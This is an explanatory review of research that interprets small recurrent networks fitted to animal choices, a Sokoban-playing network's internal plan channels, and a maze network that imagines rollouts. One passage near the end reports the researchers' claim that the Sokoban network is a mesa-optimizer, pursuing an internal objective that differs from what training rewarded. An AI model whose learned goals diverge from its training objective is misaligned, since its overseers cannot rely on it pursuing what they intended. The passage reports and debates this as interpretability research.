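The number of units a network needs is a rough estimate of how many quantities the animal's behaviour depends on. For most animals the estimate was one or two, which is unsurprising for a choice between two options. It can be too low if there are few trials or if a quantity changes very slowly, and too high if the network needs extra units to represent a complicated rule.

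Networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the standard models. Animals often complete that many, but the people in these datasets had completed only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a larger "teacher" network on all subjects' choices, labeled by subject, and then trained a small "student" network to match the teacher's probabilities for one subject. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Student networks also outperformed the standard models on all three human tasks, and did best with 5 to 20 units. However, a student may pick up patterns from other subjects, which makes it less purely a model of one individual.

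### A one-unit network as a curve

A network with one unit carries a single number between trials, so its whole behaviour fits on a graph. Ji-An and colleagues describe its state by how strongly it favours one option:

L = log (probability of the first option / probability of the second)

When L is 0, the two are equally likely, and when L is 2, the first has a probability of 88%. The graph shows the next value of L against the present one. It has a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward, which makes four in the reversal task. Where a curve crosses the diagonal, the next value equals the present one, so that preference is a fixed point. (Ji-An and colleagues plot the change in L, which contains the same information.)

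For a model-free learner with one variable, each curve is a straight line:

L_next = L + α(L* − L)

Here L* is the preference the learner would approach if the same event kept happening. Suppose α is 0.5 and L* is 3 after a reward for the first option. A learner that starts at −1, and so favours the second option, moves to 1, then 2, then 2.5 after three rewards in a row for the first option.

The Bayesian model has different curves. If it gives a 99% probability that the second option is better, one reward from the first lowers that probability only to about 98%. The model-free learner makes its largest change in this situation, because the reward is furthest from what it predicted. The table compares both models with a one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys.

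| Model | After an unrewarded choice | After a reward from a strongly disfavoured option |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | Moves towards indifference | Large change |
| Bayesian inference | Moves towards the other option | Small change |
| Network fitted to the monkey | Moves towards indifference | Large change |

The monkey therefore seems closer to a model-free learner. But the network's curves also had features that none of the standard models share. They were bent, which means the learning rate depended on how strong the monkey's preference already was. Rewards from one option could build a stronger preference than rewards from the other. After unrewarded trials, the option the monkey had just chosen mattered only when its preference was already strong.

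With two units, the graph becomes a map with an arrow at each point. In the map for one monkey, the value of an option that had just failed to pay out moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero:

Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₀(Q_other − Q_chosen)

The difference is clearest when the monkey tries the worse option. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other has 0.8, and both α and α₀ are 0.25. If the monkey gets no reward, the standard rule lowers the chosen option's value to 0.15, while the new rule raises it to 0.35. Ji-An and colleagues put this rule into an otherwise standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network. This is a good use of the method, because the result is an equation that other researchers can test without the network.

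The two-stage task is more relevant to planning. Suppose a rat chooses left, which usually leads to state 1, but this time it reaches state 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner should then favour left more strongly, while a model-based learner should switch to right, which usually leads to state 2. In the network fitted to the rats' choices, such rewards instead moved the preference towards indifference. Rats that showed this effect more strongly did better at the task (a correlation of 0.62). None of the standard models reproduced the effect, and by itself it is not clear evidence for or against planning.

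Earlier researchers had trained LSTMs to earn as much reward as possible in the two-stage task and concluded from the networks' behaviour that they used model-based learning. Ji-An and colleagues re-examined this claim by training a similar LSTM with 48 units and plotting the same kind of graph for it. The graph closely resembled that of a Bayesian model with one variable, but not those of the model-based learner or the animals. A network's choices can therefore look like planning even if it does not work out the value of each option from its likely results.

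### Making each unit carry one quantity

Using few units does not guarantee that each one is easy to interpret, since two units can both carry a mixture of two quantities. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), discourage such mixtures by penalising the network for the information it uses. Their network has five units, and a separate small feedforward network calculates the update for each. Everything a unit carries to the next trial, and every input to an update, passes through a noisy channel:

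output = m · input + noise

Training sets the multiplier m and the amount of noise, σ. If m is 0 and σ is 1, the channel carries only noise and there is no penalty. If m is near 1 and σ near 0, the channel carries information and the penalty is high. Training minimises

total error = prediction error + β · (sum of the penalties)

A channel therefore stays open only if the information it carries improves the predictions enough. A larger β gives a simpler network.

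Miller and colleagues first tested this on choices from simulated learners whose rules they knew, with 500,000 trials from each. One was a model-free learner that kept a value for each of two options. After training, two of the network's five units still carried information. Each followed one option's value and changed only when the learner chose that option. The other learner kept track of its average recent reward and its preference between the options, and used the first to update the second. The network recovered both variables and the link between them. The test was demanding because the network had to distinguish two strategies with the same number of variables.

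They then fitted networks to the choices of 20 rats between two options with drifting chances of reward. Previous researchers had put a lot of work into a model of the same data, with a fast part that seeks rewards, a slower part that repeats past choices and a very slow part that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The disentangled networks predicted the rats' choices about as well as that model, and slightly better with the smallest penalty.

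However, the strategy they found depended on β. For one rat, the largest penalty gave a single unit that mixed seeking rewards with repeating choices. A smaller penalty added a slow unit for repetition, and a smaller one still added a third, very slow unit that changed how the other two updated. In the hand-made model, the very slow part affects the choice directly but doesn't change how the other parts update. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at each of several penalties and judging which are useful. This is sensible, but the number of active units then depends on the researcher's judgment as well as the rat's behavior.

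### Replacing one part of a model at a time

A standard model may predict badly because its update rule is wrong or because the rule lacks information that people use. Hybrid models can distinguish these possibilities because each replaces a single part of a standard model with a neural network. *Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023) introduced such models for reward learning, using a public dataset.

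In February 2026 the same team published a larger study of how people remember past rewards, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. The data included 617,871 choices by 862 participants. They chose among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points, and the rewards drifted over time. The team trained each model on 80% of the participants and tested it on 86 others.

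| Model | What it adds | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | Hand-written update rule | 60.6% |
| First hybrid | A learned rule with the same information | 60.8% |
| Second hybrid | The values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Third hybrid | A separate memory of past trials | 68.3% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | No built-in structure | 68.3% |

Chance is 25%. The first hybrid could have learned almost any update rule, but it learned one close to the original and did not predict significantly better, so the standard equation was about right for the information it used. The improvements came from giving the model more information. The third hybrid predicted as well as the ordinary recurrent network, although it still processed rewards and past choices separately and added the results.

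In the standard model, an option's value is also the only memory of its past rewards. The third hybrid stores memory separately from value, in a hidden state that affects choices only indirectly, by determining how the model turns the next reward into a value. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues put the model into different memory states and then gave it the same reward. The resulting values differed greatly, and the effect could last for several dozen trials. This was a causal intervention on the model, not on a person. Some parts of the memory tracked the last few rewards, while others reflected the whole history. One part set how strongly values depended on the size of a reward. It also correlated with people's response times, which the team had not used in training.

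The separate memory also helps to explain some habits that a running average cannot. People were more likely to repeat a choice whose reward had risen, and the second and third hybrids both reproduced this preference. A running average can instead favour an option whose reward has fallen. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, it ends at 52.5 for an option that pays 40 points and then 60, but at 62.5 for one that pays 80 and then 60.

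People also sometimes tried all four options in a row, which Eckstein and colleagues interpret as systematic exploration. When the models made their own choices, the third hybrid did this more than the other hybrids but less than people (an average of 4.6 times, against 5.4). The model may produce this seemingly planned sequence as a learned pattern, without comparing possible results, because the part that handles past choices has no information about rewards.

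Another possible explanation for the third hybrid's success is that its memory captures differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to all participants, so a model with a rich memory could pick up a participant's tendency to repeat choices from the early trials and use it to predict later ones. Its memory would then partly reflect the participant's general tendencies rather than what the participant remembers. The team's further analyses suggest that this does not account for the main results, but the researchers accept that it may have contributed to some of them.

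### From predicted choices to mechanisms

Even a perfect prediction of someone's choices would not identify the mechanism behind them. Suppose one model stores the values of two options, 0.7 and 0.4, and another stores their sum, 1.1, and their difference, 0.3. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so with matching update rules the two models will always make the same choices. Choices can show what information a subject must be keeping, but not how the brain stores it. A disentangled network will tend to learn whichever version has the lower penalty, which may not be the version the brain uses.

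The studies of people choosing among four options with drifting payouts are similarly ambiguous. In the networks of Ji-An and colleagues, a reward sometimes lowered the values of the options the person had not chosen. The third hybrid cannot do this directly, because the values of those options fade at a fixed rate. But the next choice depends only on the differences between values, so lowering the other three by 5 points has the same effect on that choice as raising the chosen one by 5. The two accounts could predict different choices only on later trials. Miller and colleagues suggested comparing these methods directly on the same data, which would be a good way to see how much the explanation depends on the method.

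All three groups address part of this worry by recovering known models from simulated choices. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, simulated model-free and Bayesian learners, and their best small network predicted as well as the true model with the same number of variables. These tests show that the methods can find the right strategy when they can represent it and have enough data, but not that an animal uses a strategy they can represent.

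To check their findings on real choices, Ji-An and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish sequences of choices made by their fitted networks from those made by standard models, then applied it to the animals' own choices. This tests whether the new features are present in the behaviour, but not how the brain produces them. Miller and colleagues say that their method might not find the brain's true mechanism, and that it can be seen as "automatic hypothesis generation".

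A neural network may not be necessary for generating hypotheses. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) uses a large language model to write short programs that predict choices and that researchers can read directly. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that each of a model's parameters can be determined from the data, and checks whether those parameters are related to separate measures of the participants' cognitive traits. These separate measures are valuable because many models can predict the same choices.

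It is also unclear how well small networks will work beyond simple tasks. Ji-An and colleagues warn that the GRU's update equation may limit what a tiny network can represent. Miller and colleagues expect that much more complex tasks might require impractical amounts of data. A task that requires thinking several moves ahead would probably need a network with a larger hidden state, and the graphs that make one or two units easy to understand would no longer be enough.

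Brain recordings can help narrow down the possible mechanisms. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the full range of people's or animals' responses, including errors. These networks correctly predicted some features of activity in macaque brains, while networks trained to do the task as well as possible did not. This supports training networks to match behaviour, although the team had to generate artificial training data because real behavioural data are often too scarce. Jain (2025) simultaneously fitted a disentangled network to mice's choices and to recordings of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, and found that one set of hidden variables could account for both.

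An intervention would be a stronger test. Miller and colleagues point out that a researcher can set one unit of a fitted network to zero on selected trials and record how the network's choices change. If silencing a group of neurons on the same trials changed the animal's choices in the same way, that would be good evidence that those neurons carry the same quantity as the unit.

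## A Sokoban-playing network: finding a plan in the hidden state

One or two units were enough to predict a monkey's choices between two options, but those choices required little or no planning. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, requires a great deal of it. Moving into a box pushes it one square further, as long as the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never be moved again.

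One wrong push can therefore make a puzzle unsolvable. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target fills one target but blocks the only way in, so the player has to think about the second box before moving the first. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

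### A network with no search procedure

Programs for such puzzles usually had a model of the game's rules and a search procedure that tried out moves in the model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without either.

Their network is a stack of convolutional LSTMs. These have gates and cells like an ordinary LSTM, but the cells form sheets that match the board, with one cell for each square. Each sheet is a channel. A cell receives most of its input from the cells at its own square and the eight squares around it, through a small table of weights called a kernel, which is the same at every square. The best-known version has three layers of 32 channels and runs through all three layers three times before each move:

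s_t = f(f(f(s_(t-1), x_t), x_t), x_t)

Here s is the state of all three layers, x_t is the encoded picture of the board, and f is one pass through the layers, called a tick. The top layer's output returns to the bottom layer on the next tick, and the state carries over to the next move. A 30-move solution therefore involves a chain of 270 layer updates, none of which are visible in the moves.

The network learned from rewards alone. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. The training set had 900,000 levels with four boxes each. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a version with ordinary LSTMs, whose cells were not arranged in a grid, solved 74%.

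Guez and colleagues then held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while an ordinary LSTM showed no such gain. The board does not change during these steps, so a network that reacted to each position with a fixed rule would not benefit from them. The improvement is consistent with the network working out a solution gradually.

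This result suggests planning but does not establish it, because the hidden state is blank when a level begins and might need a few steps to settle for some other reason.

### A definition of planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. A planner should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might do all this too.

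Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a definition that depends on what happens inside. An agent plans if it

- forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- chooses its actions under their influence.

The definition does not require an explicit model of the world or any particular search method. It is close to how neuroscientists define planning in animals. Its main advantage is that researchers can test each condition separately. A habit that happens to earn rewards fails the second condition, and a pattern that predicts future moves without affecting them fails the third.

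### A map of future pushes

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a grid-shaped state would plan square by square. They trained a network like the original and looked for two facts about every square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never.

Their probes read only the 32 numbers that a layer holds at the square in question. In the middle layer, the probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four push directions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pushes and false alarms. Probes given the board itself, at the square and its eight neighbours, scored only 0.40 to 0.42. The network had therefore computed information about its future pushes that the probes could not have computed from those nine squares alone.

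At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) adapted part of this method in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found much the same thing on harder levels. Their probe for box directions scored 0.86 and correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The probe predicts which way a box will leave a given square but not when, so this result does not mean that the state contains a step-by-step schedule of the next 50 moves.

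Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a sequence of future actions. They trained larger probes, which read a layer's entire state, to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only a little better than probes that read the board. The plan represents which direction to move at particular squares more than which action to take at each future step.

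### How plans form and change

Bush and colleagues read the arrows after every tick and saw plans develop. Some paths grew forwards from boxes and others grew backwards from targets until the two met. Several paths often grew at once.

The network also revised its plans. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. That route would have cut the player off from another box, and within a few ticks the arrows switched to a longer one. In other levels, the paths for two boxes first led to the same target, and one then moved to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. The network still formed paths on boards with the player removed, though some later faded.

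Most of these are hand-picked examples from levels that the team designed, so they show what can happen but not how often. The team also measured the effect of extra time and found that the arrows got steadily better at predicting what the player would do over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks. To solve at least half of the levels with a blocked-corridor trap like the one described above, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if a path has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

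Taufeeque and his co-authors found the same kind of mistake in ordinary levels. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing these early pushes.

### Changing the plan by hand

To test whether the arrows influence the player, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a vector w for each direction, and its score for that direction is higher when the state g at a square lies further along w. The edit is simply

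g′ = g + w

They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes. Without edits, the network took the short path. They then added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long path. In a second set of 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the longer route.

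| Layer edited | Player's path | Same edit with random vectors | Box's route | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important comparison because disturbing the state along the short path was sometimes enough to divert the player, but the edits worked much better. After an edit, the arrows elsewhere on the board often changed to fit the new route, so the network seems to have adapted the rest of its plan to the change.

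Edits could also improve play. The team made another 200 levels with the corridor trap that the network could not solve without thinking steps. Adding a single arrow into the corridor, or one that sent the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed, just as extra time to think did.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2024 on ordinary hard levels. They changed the state just enough to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value, and the next push went that way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When the team counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The equivalent figures for the player's own direction were only 7.1% and 20.7%, which suggests that the network works out the boxes' routes first and fits the player's movements to them.

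If the team stopped editing partway through a bad route, the network usually found a better plan and followed that instead. The network therefore keeps recalculating its plan.

### Pacing

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and his co-authors argued that this gives the network time to compute, even though each step lowers its score.

They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the arrows were less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 of 0.51 against 0.68), and they improved about 60% faster during cycles than outside them.

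These are correlations, so the team also intervened. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, whenever the network was about to walk in a circle, the team held the player still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed exactly the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, so the extra time mattered rather than the movement.

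The team also trained new networks that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more the networks did it, while the total number of steps they spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same or fell slightly. (These networks also solved fewer levels, around 60% instead of 70%.)

The researchers call the pacing deliberate. The evidence that training encouraged it is strong, but a probe could barely detect from the hidden state whether the player was in a cycle. The network may have no representation of needing more time, and training may simply have favoured harmless moves whenever the plan is too weak to support a push.

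### Channels that hold the path

Probes combine many numbers, so they can pick up signals that merely accompany a plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study without using probes and found that many directly represent the directions of planned moves. For example, one channel is active on every square from which the player will push a box to the right.

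| Group | Channels | Meaning of activity at a square |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave in the channel's direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the player is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

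The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To test whether they serve as memory, the team erased what a channel carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to compare equal numbers, still cut the number solved by 41.3%, so the feedback mainly stores the plan.

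The network carries its plan from tick to tick mostly through the hidden state, which it keeps rewriting, and much less through the protected cells, where one might expect an LSTM to store it. When the team replaced the forget gates with their average values at the start of each move, performance fell by only 2.7%. Doing the same to the cell state reduced performance by 21%, and doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve anything.

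Each direction has several channels, partly because some cover about the next ten steps and others cover later ones. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first moving right and the second moving down. The short-term channel for "right" is active at that square first and inhibits the short-term channel for "down". A long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed, then transfers it to the short-term channel. This provides some of the timing that the map of arrows lacks.

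Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the 2024 editing test on these channels. Changing the box channels redirected the player in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the probe's 82.5%. Changing the player channels did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe.

### How a path grows

Each path channel has a clear meaning, so the kernels that connect the channels can be interpreted too. The team found that the network builds a path in a few stages.

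First, the kernels that process the picture of the board place some activity around each box and each target. Extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. In the channel for "right", a forward kernel passes activity from each square to the square on its right, where a box ends up after a push to the right. A backward kernel passes activity to the square on the left, where the box must have come from. The network has in effect learned part of the rules of Sokoban and stored them in its weights.

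Other kernels pass activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another, which lets a path turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. Negative signals at a target or beside a box cancel activity that would otherwise spread further. Activity at a wall falls well below zero.

A small corridor shows how this works. It has five squares in a row, A to E, with a box on A and a target just beyond E. The numbers below are the activity of a single "right" channel. At each update, a square's new value is the sum of its own old value and those of its neighbours in the row, with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −3. (The real network has many channels and learned weights, so this is only a sketch.)

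| Update | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two updates the fragments have met, and the channel contains the full route. Growing the route from the box alone would have taken four updates. In both cases the network performs the same addition at every square at once, so a second corridor elsewhere on the board would take no extra time.

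### How the network abandons a path

Now suppose a wall appears on D, as in the experiment by Bush and colleagues, and holds that square at −3.

| Update | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall appears | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The negative value spreads back along the path until the box no longer has an arrow to the right. The same kernels that built the path also remove it, without a separate backtracking procedure.

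Other directions then compete to replace it, because the short-term channels for different directions on each square inhibit each other. Say the box on A could also go down, and the "down" channel there receives an input of 0.6. While "right" is at 1, "down" gets 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and stays off. Once "right" falls to 0, "down" gets 0.6 and takes over.

Taufeeque and his co-authors tested both parts of this account on the network. In a 20-by-20 level, a path that grew back from the target ran into a wall and faded, and a correct path replaced it. When they forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the path didn't fade, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at places where a path was about to fade next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where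 competition between directions can also make a path fade.

To test the competition, they built a level with two equally good routes. Normally, only one route was still active within a couple of steps. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

The remaining stages turn the plan into a move. The network copies each box's path into the player channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. It fills in the player's walk to the box much as it extends a box's route. Another set of channels picks out the arrow at the player's current position and spreads it across the whole board, and the final layers read off the move. Changing this last set of channels controlled the player's next move in 99.7% of cases. After the player moves, the new picture of the board cancels the arrow the player just followed.

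Four more networks with different starting weights also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most had a clear pattern of competition. In the original network, the competition appeared after about 19 million steps of training, less than 1% of the total.

### Larger puzzles

If the network had memorised solutions for small boards, its method should fail on larger ones. The convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the final part, which chooses a move, accepts only the original 10 by 10 size. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced that part with a 135-parameter probe, which chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium levels.

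With this rather crude substitute, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 that fitted the original size. Some solved levels had three or four times the area of the training levels, and one required 128 thinking steps. But the network failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it was given.

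According to the 2025 study, this happens because activity fades as a path gets longer, and training had only required the weights to sustain paths that fit on a small board. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25, though larger factors sometimes made the activity chaotic. The successful repair is some of the best evidence that this account is right, because the researchers predicted it from the mechanism.

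### Is this search?

Explicit search programs such as A* work differently. A* keeps a list of the positions it has reached and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The 2025 study lists four components that search methods share, which allows a comparison with the network.

| Component | A* | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete board positions | One shared map of arrows |
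| Rules for moving between states | Exact | Kernels that shift activity by one square, with negative values at walls |
| What to extend next | The most promising position | Many paths at once, straight ahead before turning |
| How to choose a plan | Lowest total cost | Strongest activity |

The most important difference, in the last row, is that the network doesn't seem to compare route lengths, even though it usually takes the shortest route. The team built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route drawn in. The network chose the longer route, because that route's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally takes short routes because they connect first.

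In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no sign that it considered several plans at once or attached a value to each. Levels that required more work from A* also did not consistently require more thinking steps from the network. The later study overturns the first point by showing two routes growing side by side before one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues now suggest that the activity itself acts as a value, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it.

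They go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Their evidence is that training penalized the network for every step, while the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect the length of a route. So what the network computes differs from what training rewarded, though the difference is harmless here. Whether "goal" is the right word for a tendency to connect boxes to targets is debatable.

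By Bush and colleagues' definition, the network plans. It forms sequences of future pushes, and editing them changes what it does. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker. The network rejects routes that run into walls, and it can drop a route that would trap the player, but nobody has shown that it estimates how good a complete plan is before choosing it. It also does not simulate whole sequences of moves one after another.

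### What remains unexplained

Extension, fading and competition explain how the network finds a route for one box. A level has four boxes, and much of the difficulty of Sokoban is choosing the order of the pushes. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. They also report that moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can alter the plan for no apparent reason.

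The network also handles conflicts between boxes inconsistently. Bush and colleagues saw it reassign one of two boxes that were heading for the same target, but the 2024 study includes a level in which it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on one target. Twenty-one channels still have no label. They are among the non-path channels, and erasing that whole group had a smaller but not negligible effect.

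It is also unclear how much of the success in reading this network would carry over to others. Each part of its state corresponds to a square of the board, so a researcher who suspects that the network plans a push to the right knows where to look for it. The same weights apply everywhere, so a kernel has the same meaning across the whole board. When Bush and colleagues tried to read a list of actions from the same state, instead of a map, they recovered very little. If they had tried only that, they might have concluded that there was no plan.

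The feedforward network from the 2024 study helps separate the effects of the grid and recurrence. It also has a grid but keeps no hidden state between moves, and a probe could decode its planned pushes almost as well, with an F1 of 0.85. So a network can form a readable plan without a loop. However, the feedforward network had to start again at each step, so its plan did not improve from one step to the next. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the recurrent network, despite having more than twice as many parameters. The two designs differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the loop lets the network continue work it has already begun. The plans are probably readable because of the grid. The ordinary LSTM that solved 74% of levels has no grid to guide a search for its plans, if it makes any.

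## A maze-solving network that chooses when to think

The Sokoban network ran the same number of ticks before every move, so it could get extra computing time only by pacing or when researchers held the player still. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), the network chooses at every step whether to move or to spend a little time on a rollout, an imagined sequence of moves. This lets researchers compare when the network runs rollouts with when people stop to think. The design builds on an earlier idea about how a network can learn without changing its weights.

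### Learning with fixed weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained an LSTM on a long series of gambling problems. In each one, the network chose repeatedly between two options that paid out with different, unknown probabilities. Its inputs included its last choice and the resulting reward. They then froze the trained weights and gave the network new problems. The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms.

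Since the weights could not change, the hidden state must have carried whatever the network learned about each new problem. Slow training of the weights had produced a second, much faster kind of learning in the hidden state. This faster learning was suited to the problems the network had trained on. For example, if the two probabilities always added up to 1 in training, a loss on the left was evidence that the right was better, so the network found the better option sooner.

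Wang and colleagues proposed that prefrontal cortex and the areas it connects to work in the same way. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections over many tasks, and the resulting circuit then learns quickly within each task through its activity. They supported this with simulations of six sets of findings. One simulation was based on an experiment from the 1940s in which monkeys chose six times between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which gave food, and then started again with a new pair. Experienced monkeys guessed once and then stayed with the right object, wherever it was placed. The simulated network learned to do much the same with images it had never seen.

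The simulations were designed to match the findings qualitatively, so they show that the proposal could explain them, but not that it is the correct explanation. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) and *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) also link this kind of learning to prefrontal areas.

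### The maze and the rollout

Wang's network acts immediately at every step, so it cannot explain why people sometimes pause. To study these pauses, Jensen and colleagues designed a 4-by-4 maze with walls and a hidden goal. The edges wrapped around, so a player who left on one side reappeared on the opposite side. Once the player found the goal, the game moved them to a random square and they had to return to the goal. The aim was to return as many times as possible in 20 seconds, after which a new maze began.

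The network was a GRU with 100 units. It received its location, the positions of the walls, its last action and reward, and the time, but not the location of the goal, which it had to find and remember. Its main output was a probability for each of the four moves and for a rollout. It also learned a world model that predicted where each move would lead and where the goal was.

In a rollout, the network picks an imagined move using its current probabilities for the four moves. The world model predicts the next square, and the program computes the input the network would receive there. This imagined input updates a temporary copy of the hidden state, and the network picks another move. The rollout ends when it reaches the goal location the network predicts, or after eight moves.

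The network then continues from its real location and its original hidden state. The only thing it keeps is the result r, a list of the imagined moves and one bit for whether they reached the goal. This result enters the next update as extra input:

h_(k+1) = φ(x_(k+1), r, h_k)

Here φ is the GRU's update and x is the ordinary input. Each move took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds and each rollout took 120 milliseconds, so thinking left less time for moving.

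The team trained five copies of the network on 8 million episodes each, drawn from about 270 million possible mazes, and rewarded them for reaching the goal. Nothing in the training specified when to use rollouts. After training, with their weights fixed, the networks used rollouts on about 30% of steps and took routes close to the shortest possible.

### Why imagining a path helps

A rollout can improve the network's choice even though it provides no new information about the maze. The immediate choice comes from a single update and may be poor in an unfamiliar maze. A rollout can apply the world model up to eight times in a row, which can reveal a dead end that the single update missed.

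Suppose the network is at a junction where going right leads to the goal in three moves and going left leads into a dead end, which adds four moves. The network's hidden state gives left a probability of 60% and right 40%. The probabilities here and in the table are made up. Only the durations come from the study.

| Imagined path | Chance of imagining it | Result | Probability of left afterwards | Probability of right afterwards |
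|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | Misses the goal | 30% | 70% |
| Right | 40% | Reaches the goal | 20% | 80% |

Without a rollout, the network takes an average of 0.6 × 2,800 + 0.4 × 1,200 = 2,160 milliseconds. With one, the overall chance of going left falls to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%. The average time, including the rollout, is then 120 + 0.26 × 2,800 + 0.74 × 1,200 = 1,736 milliseconds, so thinking saves about 0.4 seconds. If the network had given right a probability of 95%, the average without thinking would be 1,280 milliseconds. A rollout could then save at most 80 milliseconds but would take 120, so the network should move without one.

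Jensen and colleagues checked that the trained networks work like this. From the same maze, location and hidden state, they drew rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The network became more likely to make the first move of the successful rollout and less likely to make the first move of the unsuccessful one. Because everything else was identical, the result of the rollout must have caused the difference.

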